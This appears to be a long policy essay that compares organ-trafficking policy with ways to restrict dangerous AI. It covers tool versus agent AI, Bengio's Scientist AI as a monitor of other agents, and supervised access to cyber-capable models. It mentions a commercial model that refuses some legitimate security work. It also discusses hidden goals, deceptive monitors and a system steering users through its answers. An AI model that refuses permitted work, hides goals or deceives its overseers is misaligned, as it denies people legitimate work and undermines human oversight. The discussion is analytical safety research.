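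Kenya's Ministry of Health said in *Alleged Organ Trafficking at Mediheal Hospital* (2025) that investigators who visited the hospital in December 2023 had found too little documentation to verify how donors and recipients were related. They recommended a trafficking investigation. After DW's report, the ministry suspended transplants at the hospital. The hospital maintains that its transplants were legal and that it had no part in finding donors.

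A 72-year-old Israeli patient at Mediheal told the reporters that at his age he had no chance of getting a kidney in Israel. A German patient whose earlier transplant had failed faced a wait of eight to ten years for another. Even a large increase in lawful supply may not help such patients much, because doctors still have to decide who goes first. The remaining buyers are likely to be those whom the lawful system turns away or keeps waiting longest, and some will pay almost any price.

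### Paying donors in Iran

Iran has allowed payment for kidneys since 1988. Before then, it had little capacity for transplants. *How a compensated kidney donation program facilitates the sale of human organs* reports only 112 transplants from 1967 to 1985. The government helped some patients pay for operations overseas.

Under Iran's new system, a patients' charity connects people who need a kidney with people willing to sell one, so neither side needs a broker. The government pays the hospital costs and gives the seller a payment and health insurance. *A review of the possibility of adopting financially driven live donor kidney* says that Iran eliminated its waiting list in 1999. Patients had earlier travelled to India for paid transplants, and many caught hepatitis or had surgical complications.

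Waiting lists leave out patients whom doctors never referred, so an empty list doesn't prove that everyone who needed a kidney got one. But more than half of Iranians with end-stage kidney disease have a working transplant, according to *Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living Kidney Donation*, an economic study of donation in Britain. On that evidence, paying donors shortened the waiting list more than anything Israel tried.

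The evidence on sellers is more troubling. The British study cites reports that 60 percent of sellers had poor health afterwards. *A fair exchange*, which argues for compensating donors in England, cites a study of 60 Iranian donors in which 78 percent were satisfied and 22 percent regretted donating. A sample of 60 is small, and neither figure shows how the same people would have fared with both kidneys.

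Losing a kidney need not be so harmful. Wasser and colleagues cite an estimate that donation causes kidney failure in about 27 of every 10,000 donors within 15 years. Poor screening and aftercare could explain much of the difference. At least one of the 60 Iranian donors had high blood pressure, and both papers criticise the care that donors received. Better medical care could fix some of this, but not the poverty that leads people to sell.

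### Objections to payment

Critics say that offering money coerces the poor. Roth (2026), in *Some major themes in Moral Economics*, thinks this objection is too broad, because many people do jobs they would never do without pay. That reply is reasonable when the seller is a well-informed adult with good medical care, but it doesn't address the case of the Kenyan seller who said that doctors gave him documents in English, which he couldn't read, and told him nothing about the risks.

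Banning payment doesn't end that kind of exploitation, as Kenya shows. A lawful buyer could offer much more than $2,000 and guarantee years of medical care. But most sellers would probably still be poor, and *A fair exchange* reports that researchers in Iran found subtle pressures on donors, though no outright coercion.

Another worry is that payment crowds out unpaid donations, since a brother may be less willing to go through surgery if the family can pay a stranger. In Iran, only 12 percent of living donors give to someone they know, according to the British study, whereas in Britain more than 90 percent do. This difference is consistent with crowding out, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

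Israel may show the same effect in reverse. It had 56 living donors in a typical year before the law and 117 in 2011, only 32 of whom Matnat Chaim had found. Some of the other 85 may have been relatives who would have let an insurer buy a kidney abroad a few years earlier. But Israel had also started reimbursing donors' expenses, and The Forward's *Israel Sees Spike in Organ Donation* reports that the country launched a kidney exchange programme in 2011, so the change in insurance can't explain the whole increase.

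Even if payment crowds out some gifts, total supply can still rise. Roth gives the example of blood plasma. Many countries won't pay plasma donors, almost always collect too little from volunteers, and buy the rest from the United States, which does pay donors. Payment also didn't prevent Iran from developing donation after death. Moeindarbari and Feizi's *Kidneys for Sale*, a study of the market in the city of Mashhad, reports that dead donors now provide more than half of transplants. The British study puts their share of donated kidneys in Iran at only 12 percent, perhaps because it relies on older data.

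In *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019), Elías, Lacetera and Macis asked 2,666 Americans to judge different ways of compensating kidney donors, and varied how many extra transplants each would produce. Many respondents supported payment and many opposed it regardless of the number of extra transplants, but about a fifth would switch to supporting it if the increase in supply was large enough. Respondents particularly disliked having patients pay donors directly, which they thought unfair.

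Better evidence that payment works would change some minds, perhaps enough to affect a close vote, but it wouldn't end the disagreement. Doctors may be becoming slightly more open to payment. Roth points out that the American Society of Transplantation has agreed to examine the legal, ethical and practical issues in a pilot study of financial incentives.

### Kidneys from pigs

If transplanted pig kidneys lasted, patients might no longer have a reason to buy human ones, because breeders could raise as many pigs as patients needed. Scientists edit the pigs' genes to make the human immune system less likely to attack the organ.

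Tim Andrews, an American, received a genetically modified pig kidney in early 2025. Kuta (2026) reports in *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive* that it kept him off dialysis for a record 271 days and was the first to sustain a patient until he could receive a human kidney. Earlier operations were one-off experiments on very sick patients, but in 2025 American regulators allowed two companies, United Therapeutics and eGenesis, to begin formal trials with a few dozen patients each.

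Nine months off dialysis is a long time, but a transplanted human kidney usually lasts much longer. About four in five Americans aged 65 or older who receive a kidney from a living donor are alive with it still working five years later. For now, a pig kidney can help someone wait for a human one, but it would have to last much longer to put kidney brokers out of business.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

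The Israeli case suggests that a lawful alternative can shrink an illicit market without eliminating it, and that it helps to close the illicit route at the same time. Most patients can't easily find $100,000 for an operation, so Israel could close much of that route by regulating the few insurers paying for them. A ban on a cheap AI product couldn't be enforced this way, because users could afford the product on their own.

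AI suppliers also have to turn some customers away. If a company offers a powerful model only to approved laboratories, it will reject some would-be criminals, but also honest researchers without the right credentials. Like the 72-year-old in Eldoret, those it rejects may go to whoever will serve them. A supplier that wants to shrink the unsupervised market therefore has to care about wrongful rejections as well as wrongful approvals.

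The biggest difference is that people object to the sale of a kidney, not to the kidney itself. Ben's kidney is just as useful to Carla as one from a broker, so an exchange can remove the sale without giving her a worse kidney. With dangerous AI, people object to what the system can do. A restricted version has to lack some of that ability, which may be what the customer wanted.

A safer AI product would be much less likely to run short than donated kidneys. Israel needed a separate volunteer for every extra living-donor transplant, whereas a company that has built a good restricted AI system can serve another customer for the cost of the computing power.

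## Designing AI that is less dangerous and still useful

A supplier who wants to make an AI system safer has to decide what to remove from it. Most proposals would remove autonomy, on the theory that buyers need it less than they need intelligence. That theory is harder to believe now that AI agents work well.

### Three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes advanced AI by its autonomy (how independently it acts), generality (how many kinds of tasks it can handle) and intelligence (how well it does them). He argues that people can manage systems that are high in one of these properties, or in two with much more effort, but that nobody could control a machine that matched the best humans on all three. A supplier could therefore remove any one property and keep the other two.

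Here is how some familiar systems compare, very roughly:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | Superhuman in one field |
| Driverless car | High | Low | Good at driving |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| AI agent of late 2026 | High | High | High but uneven |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, fits the theory well. It does this better than any person, but it only works when a researcher gives it a protein, and it can't do anything else. A driverless car acts for hours without anyone approving its decisions, and it can kill people, but those deaths would usually come one crash at a time, so a regulator could count them and take the cars off the road.

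AI agents are harder to classify. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that general systems still needed constant human oversight. The best agents now finish many jobs without it, so they are much closer to having all three properties.

The theory is about losing control of a machine, and it covers misuse less well. A murderer could use a narrow program that designs poisons even if the program can't act on its own. Keep The Future Human concedes in its chapter on tools that a tool isn't inherently safe, and compares it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. For systems that do act alone, it proposes that their makers state the probability of a failure and justify that number, as engineers do for other dangerous machines.

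Autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to remove and to restore. Making a chatbot autonomous can take little more than a short program that carries out its suggestions and returns the results to it, whereas making a narrow system general usually takes a lot of new training.

### Tools and services

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) made an early case for removing autonomy from AI. He was explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, didn't recommend the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver can ignore it.

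Karnofsky divided the work of such software into two steps. The program first calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given the data it has. A tool then displays that action, whereas an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the steps, they can build a highly intelligent system that doesn't carry out the actions it selects. The programming system that waits for an engineer's approval works this way.

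Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that this called for security measures to stop them. He may be right, but his answer implies that a good tool doesn't remove the motive for building an agent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, wrote for the institute that displaying a plan is less safe than it sounds, because a system has to choose what to tell the user and may base that choice on how it will affect the user. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which ends the disease at no treatment cost. Human approval is also weak protection when nobody can check the answer, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly codes for a cure for cancer.

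Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally works by giving advice. A car corrects a skid without waiting for the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, too fast for a person to approve each one. Most software runs without prompting anyone, so people notice it less than the programs that prompt them.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) questioned whether advanced AI had to resemble a single mind. He explained his reasoning in slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. AI research and development is a collection of tasks. As developers automate those tasks, AI speeds up the creation of more AI, until there is a service for nearly anything people want done, including creating new services. Together the services are then general, although no single service has to be. One might find faults in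 a company's code, another might write fixes and a third might test them.

Unlike Karnofsky's tools, these services can act. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing superintelligence*, Drexler described agents as useful products of an economy built on such services, but not as central to it. In a later passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of worries about agents was "assumed, not debated". The services model therefore gives a reason to think people could have general capabilities without a general agent, but no reason to think they would prefer that. Companies now sell general agents that use narrower programs as needed.

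### Why tools become agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose to agents on both usefulness and intelligence.

The safety tax of an approval step rises as AI improves, because the step takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a programming system takes 60 minutes to write a fix and an engineer takes 10 minutes to approve it. Skipping approval would save 14 percent of the time. If a better model writes the fix in 5 minutes, skipping approval would cut the total from 15 minutes to 5, making the work three times as fast.

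The person in the loop may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, Branwen reports, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

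An agent can always decline to act and just give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps.

Branwen's most original claim is that acting makes a system learn better. A system that chooses its next experiment, or the examples it studies, can learn more from the same effort. Researchers who analyse a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. A system that can't make such choices would be less intelligent as well as less convenient.

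Finally, buyers want results. A driver wants to reach the destination, and directions are a poor substitute. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. The Pentagon had promised to keep a human in control of its armed drones, but by 2019 its papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would audit only after they had acted.

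Much of this has held up well, but the logical point leaves out accidents. An agent can do everything a tool can, and also things its owner would want to prevent, such as deleting the customer database. The claim about learning uses "action" very broadly. Branwen's examples include a neural network concentrating on one part of an image, and a program adjusting its own training. A system could do both without being able to send an email or spend money. A tool would be at a disadvantage in running physical experiments, however.

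There are also many options between advice and full autonomy. A trading firm can let its program act without asking but limit what it trades and how much it can lose. The programming system could likewise install minor repairs without approval and wait for the engineer only on risky ones. If one repair in ten needs approval, the average time falls from 15 minutes to 6, compared with 5 for the unrestricted version. This removes most of the unrestricted version's speed advantage, as long as there is a reliable way to identify risky repairs.

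### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that could make that judgement. He began the work in the spring of 2024, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, and it grew into LawZero, a non-profit laboratory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original design for Scientist AI, which keeps intelligence and generality but removes goals and "affordances", the paper's term for the means of acting on the world.

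The 2025 design has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses the theories to answer questions. It doesn't just pick the best theory. It weights each one by how probable the theory is given the data:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose someone asks whether a repair will delete customer records. The system gives 80 percent to a theory on which nothing uses the altered file, so the risk is 1 percent. It gives 20 percent to a theory on which a nightly program reads the file, so the risk is 60 percent. The answer is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 12.8 percent. A system that relied on its favourite theory would have said 1 percent, and the engineer might have gone home.

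*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea in much more detail. A *Predictor* takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. It can answer at once or use an *Explainer*, which suggests other statements that bear on the question, much as a sketch of a proof helps a mathematician judge a conjecture. The Predictor estimates how likely those statements are and averages over them.

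The training data can be mostly the same text that companies use for chatbots, but with labels added. Measurements, mathematical proofs and the outputs of computer programs are labeled as facts, and nearly everything else is labeled as something that someone said. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the Predictor has to explain why they wrote it, and the best explanation is that they are wrong. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) uses this example in its summary of an interview with Bengio. An ordinary language model instead learns to continue such text, and Bengio thinks it can pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, by doing so.

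The other main safeguard is *consequence-invariance*, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of such rewards with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict its World Cup result. The footballer can guarantee a correct prediction by predicting a loss and then playing badly. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data, so it gains nothing from making its forecasts come true. Developers can record what happened after a forecast, but only as data for a later training run.

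The formal definition requires that training not favour one future over another when the system's starting assumptions make them interchangeable. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, partly in response to the Predictor's own forecasts. If left and right are interchangeable, the Predictor's push at −3 must be the reverse of its push at 3, and it can't push at all at zero. So it can't steer the marker to 5 from every starting point, because that would require pushing right at zero. It could still steer the marker to zero, since that treats both sides alike. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper doesn't analyse.

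Before the system releases an answer, a *guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is with and without the release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, but also a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction". The guardrail compares the odds of harm in the two cases. If the chance of harm were 1 percent without the answer, releasing it would multiply the odds by about 42.

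### What the safety case proves

The central result of the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If we group all the Predictors that training might start from by how well they fit the data, R is the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

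Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a disaster would require many false reassurances that fit together, and random errors would almost never do that. They expect C to be small because no training signal favours such a pattern.

The inequality is simple algebra, so the case depends on those two expectations, and nobody has measured either number for a real system. Counting combinations of errors may also mislead, because one simple hidden goal in a network could produce all the false reassurances at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that the pattern would still be rare, and that the Predictor's answers would fit the data worse unless the Explainer revealed the goal. They acknowledge that a network might contain beliefs that it can't express in words.

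The paper covers only hidden goals in a single Predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several Predictors, or agents built on top of one. It gives requirements for labelling the data but no finished method, which is a big gap because someone has to decide which of billions of sentences count as facts.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, said the design involved no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, a buyer who wants the code repaired would still face a safety tax, because accurate predictions aren't finished work.

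LawZero's practical work was at an early stage when 80,000 Hours interviewed Bengio in April 2026. It planned to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and data. It also planned to adapt existing open-weight models. This would lose the mathematical guarantees but could quickly show whether greater honesty made the models less capable. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model to rival the leading ones would cost billions. Critics worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

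### The line between predicting and acting

Raymond D, a commenter on LessWrong, liked the direction of the original proposal but thought it drew "an overly sharp distinction" between agents and other systems. For example, a program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player if someone always plays the move it rates highest, even though the program itself hasn't changed.

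A defender can answer that the training still matters. Rewarding a system for a company's share price over several years selects it for its power to change the world, while scoring each of its predictions against fixed data does not. An honest forecast may still affect the world when people act on it, but developers did not select it for those effects. This is a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals, and the 2026 paper's emphasis on consequence-invariance strengthens it.

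However, it doesn't make the whole arrangement safe. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that if someone asked how to cure cancer, an honest answer might include building an agent to do it. It also argues that actively seeking information is the best way to do science, which is close to Branwen's claim about learning.

Bengio himself now wants to build agents. He told 80,000 Hours that they are "what the world is demanding" and that the Predictor could become one. A program would ask it how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal while staying safe, then take a suitable action. This works like Raymond D's chess player, with an added safety condition. Bengio believes he can extend the guarantees to such an agent, but the published safety case doesn't cover one. The same model would both choose the actions and judge their safety, so a blind spot could affect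 both.

This kind of agent could be a much better substitute than a system that only answers questions, because it would do what customers already pay other agents to do. But it would lack the feature that made Scientist AI easiest to trust, which was that it wasn't an agent.

### A monitor for other companies' agents

LawZero's nearest goal is to have the Predictor watch existing agents and block actions that seem too dangerous. Bengio argues that an honest monitor would be a clear improvement because the ones companies use now might themselves be deceptive.

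But using Scientist AI to monitor agents makes it a complement to them. Each hour of monitoring requires an agent to monitor, and a company that trusts its monitor will probably run more agents. If the monitor prevents 80 percent of the harm from each hour of use, total harm falls unless use grows at least fivefold. That may be an excellent tradeoff for ordinary accidents. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to stop building agents, and it doesn't protect against a developer who leaves the monitor out.

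In their original plan, Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses: monitoring, helping human scientists, and helping to build superintelligent AI more safely. Only helping scientists is mainly a substitute for agents. The third use would bring superintelligence closer, so it is poorly suited to anyone who hopes safer products will remove the demand for superintelligence.

### How large the gap is

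*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measured how often the agents' work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent that November, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

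These scores measure what agents can do alone. A substitute would compete by helping a professional, so buyers would compare the cost of the two options. Suppose a professional with a restricted tool charges $300 for a project. An agent's attempt costs $20, checking it costs $100, and if the attempt fails, the customer hires the professional. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying the agent first costs about $413 on average, so it is cheaper to go straight to the professional. At 41.3 percent, trying the agent first costs $296, about the same as hiring the professional. At 80 percent, it would cost $180.

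The prices are invented, but at any similar prices, a customer who had no use for an agent in 2025 could soon prefer one. At 80 percent, checking accounts for more than half of the $180, so the customer has a financial incentive to skip the check, but the check also keeps a person in control.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's research agents completed, without help, 46 percent of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code that serves models to users. The gap a tool has to close therefore varies widely by task, even within one company.

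The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That shows strong demand, though from people who build agents and don't pay for their own usage. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also says laboratories make AI agentic because users want it. A source that warns about AI has some reason to stress this, but Bengio agrees, even though he would have every reason to deny it.

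### Which wants a tool could meet

A tool competes best with an agent where another step takes much longer than human approval. If a drug trial takes five years, removing an hour of review saves almost no time. Branwen's example of a tool is a program that predicts which chemicals would make useful drugs and leaves doctors to run the trials. Diagnosis also suits a tool, because a doctor usually has to approve the treatment anyway and can use an honest estimate of how likely each diagnosis is.

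Much of science is similar. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* recounts that he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent, in 2024, and within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own unpublished one ranked first. A tool could also supply a ranked list like this. People still had to test the ideas in a laboratory. If robots took over the testing, human approval would become a bigger share of the delay.

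Keep The Future Human argues that scientists with good tools could achieve nearly everything people want from more dangerous AI, but accepts that some cures would come later and calls this "a real cost". Patients who are dying now would bear much of it.

A tool is much less suited to programming. A program can often test its own repairs in seconds, so waiting for approval soon takes up most of the time. A substitute would probably have to be an agent with limits, like the version that asks the engineer only about risky repairs.

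Companionship requires hardly any autonomy. Lonely people want conversation, which an AI can provide without access to their bank accounts. But removing autonomy doesn't make a companion safe, because it can still flatter a vulnerable person or encourage a delusion. Scientist AI wouldn't flatter anyone, but LawZero never trains the Predictor to play a conversational role, and few lonely people would accept probability estimates in place of conversation.

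## Supervised access to dangerous capabilities

An AI system that finds flaws in its owner's code can also find them in other people's. Requiring human approval before it acts doesn't prevent misuse, because criminals will approve their own attacks. A supplier can't easily remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one, since attackers and defenders both start by finding the flaw. But it can choose its customers and monitor what they do. This supervised access is an option between open sale and a ban.

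### Structured access

Toby Shevlane (2022) worked out much of the theory of supervised access in *Structured Access*, at the University of Oxford. AI developers at the time were mostly debating what to publish and what to keep secret. Shevlane thought they were overlooking that a model is both information people can copy and a tool people can use.

A developer who publishes a model can't give people just enough information for the good uses. Microsoft researchers tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users either couldn't generate any or found replacement code online and had a fully working chatbot.

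Structured access lets people use an AI model without getting the information they would need to copy it. *Use controls* determine who may use the model and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from removing the use controls or building their own version without them. Both are much easier to enforce if the model stays on the developer's computers. Even then, a customer could train a new model on the original's answers, so Shevlane suggests limiting how many questions each customer can ask.

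### The restricted releases of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of structured access, but the stakes were fairly low because the main worries were harms such as spam and disinformation. Claude Mythos Preview was a harder case. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

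Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers had anything as good. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, many in power, water and healthcare. It estimates that a major attack on most of Anthropic's partners could affect more than 100 million people.

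That month Anthropic also began selling Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of Mythos 5. An Anthropic manager told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 would also refuse some legitimate security work. Supervised access was for people whose work Fable 5 couldn't do.

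OpenAI has a similar programme for cyber defenders. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, it committed $10 million in credits to teams that find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The programme for businesses and security professionals is now called Daybreak.

Biology has a smaller equivalent. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the website mythos.one, Fable 5.1 either declines risky life-science requests or passes them to another model, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes those limits for vetted researchers. Shevlane used an older precedent from laboratories that make DNA to order, which are supposed to screen orders so that they don't supply someone building a biological weapon.

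### Checking the users

A supervised channel starts with an identity check. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks applicants for extra identification and details of their professional work. OpenAI doesn't expect this to prevent all misuse, and combines it with other safeguards. That expectation is realistic, because a check can confirm that an applicant works for a security firm but can't predict whether they will misuse the access.

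The supplier also has to decide what approved users may do. OpenAI's trusted users may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security professionals outside Glasswing with three tiers, all of which include its most capable models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). claudenews (2026), in *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, lists them as Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. A *red team* attacks a system with its owner's permission to test whether it can get in. Someone who only studies malware doesn't need a model that will attack systems, so tiers can make the channel useful to more people without giving everyone the most dangerous version.

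Logging lets the supplier check whether users keep to those purposes. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an earlier version of the rules, required participants to let Anthropic keep their data. Organisations whose contracts normally forbid this could set up a separate workspace that allowed it. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters.

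Like witnessed doses of hydromorphone, logging probably puts off some honest users. For example, a security firm may have promised its clients never to let anyone else store their code. Logs are also harder to interpret in cybersecurity than in most fields, because an attacker and a hired tester can type the same request. The tester has the target owner's permission, but that usually isn't visible to the model.

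### Outside evaluators

Users have to trust a supplier's account of its safeguards unless somebody else can check it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

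OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, published five days after the October announcement, suggests that this kind of access is useful. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that were left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's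 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence, though. Examiners work for the government, and a bank can't refuse them. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could presumably stop inviting them. METR's review also covered what the models might do, not whether criminals get through the vetting. Supervised access needs an outside check on both.

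### Withdrawal and the US government

The last control is the power to cut off access, either for one user or for everyone at once. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could make a developer do this.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, told officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered, helped by a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners with the government. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

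Ten days later the Commerce Department applied the export controls that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". The government approved a broad launch in early July. It had reportedly finished the voluntary framework by August, but declined to publish it.

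Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. He makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, where he works. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. But the government now sets the standard, influences who gets early access and approves the public release, and after what happened to Anthropic, a company has good reason to think that refusing would harm it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

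One objection to Conner's label is that no law requires a developer to take part and OpenAI agreed to the government's request, though I doubt that reassures OpenAI much. A better objection is that the label makes the arrangement sound better than it is, since a normal licence has published criteria and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this version arbitrary and after the fact, and notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

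Government vetting could improve supervised access, because intelligence agencies know things about applicants that a software company doesn't. It could also be abused. Conner points out that no publicly known safeguard would stop an administration from approving its own party as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other party. Several bills before Congress would put such powers into law. For now, customers considering whether to depend on a supervised model have to plan for the possibility of losing access overnight, for reasons that neither they nor the supplier control.

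### How many flaws defenders have fixed

By May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws, rather than finding them, now limited security, and later figures support this.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That is a repair rate of about 4 percent. The ledger grew by nearly 12,000 findings between September 8 and November 2, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*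 (2026).

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these numbers against Anthropic's dashboard and found them accurate but incomplete. The dashboard shows that maintainers have released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws (about 12 percent), sometimes without ever replying to Anthropic. Many reports were also recent, so maintainers had had little time to act. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which Cornelißen thinks may explain its sharp tone.

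The ledger also leaves out any repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, although such repairs were a large part of Glasswing's purpose. claudenews repeats an Anthropic figure of 129,000 verified findings by partners, but warns that verified flaws haven't necessarily been fixed. So we can't tell from the public evidence how much safer Glasswing has made the world's software. When Anthropic (2026) launched a wider security programme in October, it said it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

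Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Anthropic says that 94.2 percent of its findings are genuine, but this figure covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had checked, about a sixth of the total. Its newer scanning service sends projects unchecked reports if they ask for them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by November. They rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. One project may not be typical, but repeated false alarms will probably make volunteers slower to open later reports.

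A less powerful product may have done better at repairs. Claude Security, which Anthropic built on a model anyone could buy, helped users patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. That is more than three times the 629 repairs on the dashboard. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a company fixing its own code doesn't have to persuade a stranger to fix it. But it suggests that ordinary products can meet much of the demand for better security, with supervised access reserved for the rest.

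### Leakage through resale and open-weight models

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

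Resold access is a lot like a resold hydromorphone tablet, except that the supplier keeps some control over it. Because the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can look for an account that looks as if fifty people are using it and close it. The buyer may then find another account, but at some cost and inconvenience.

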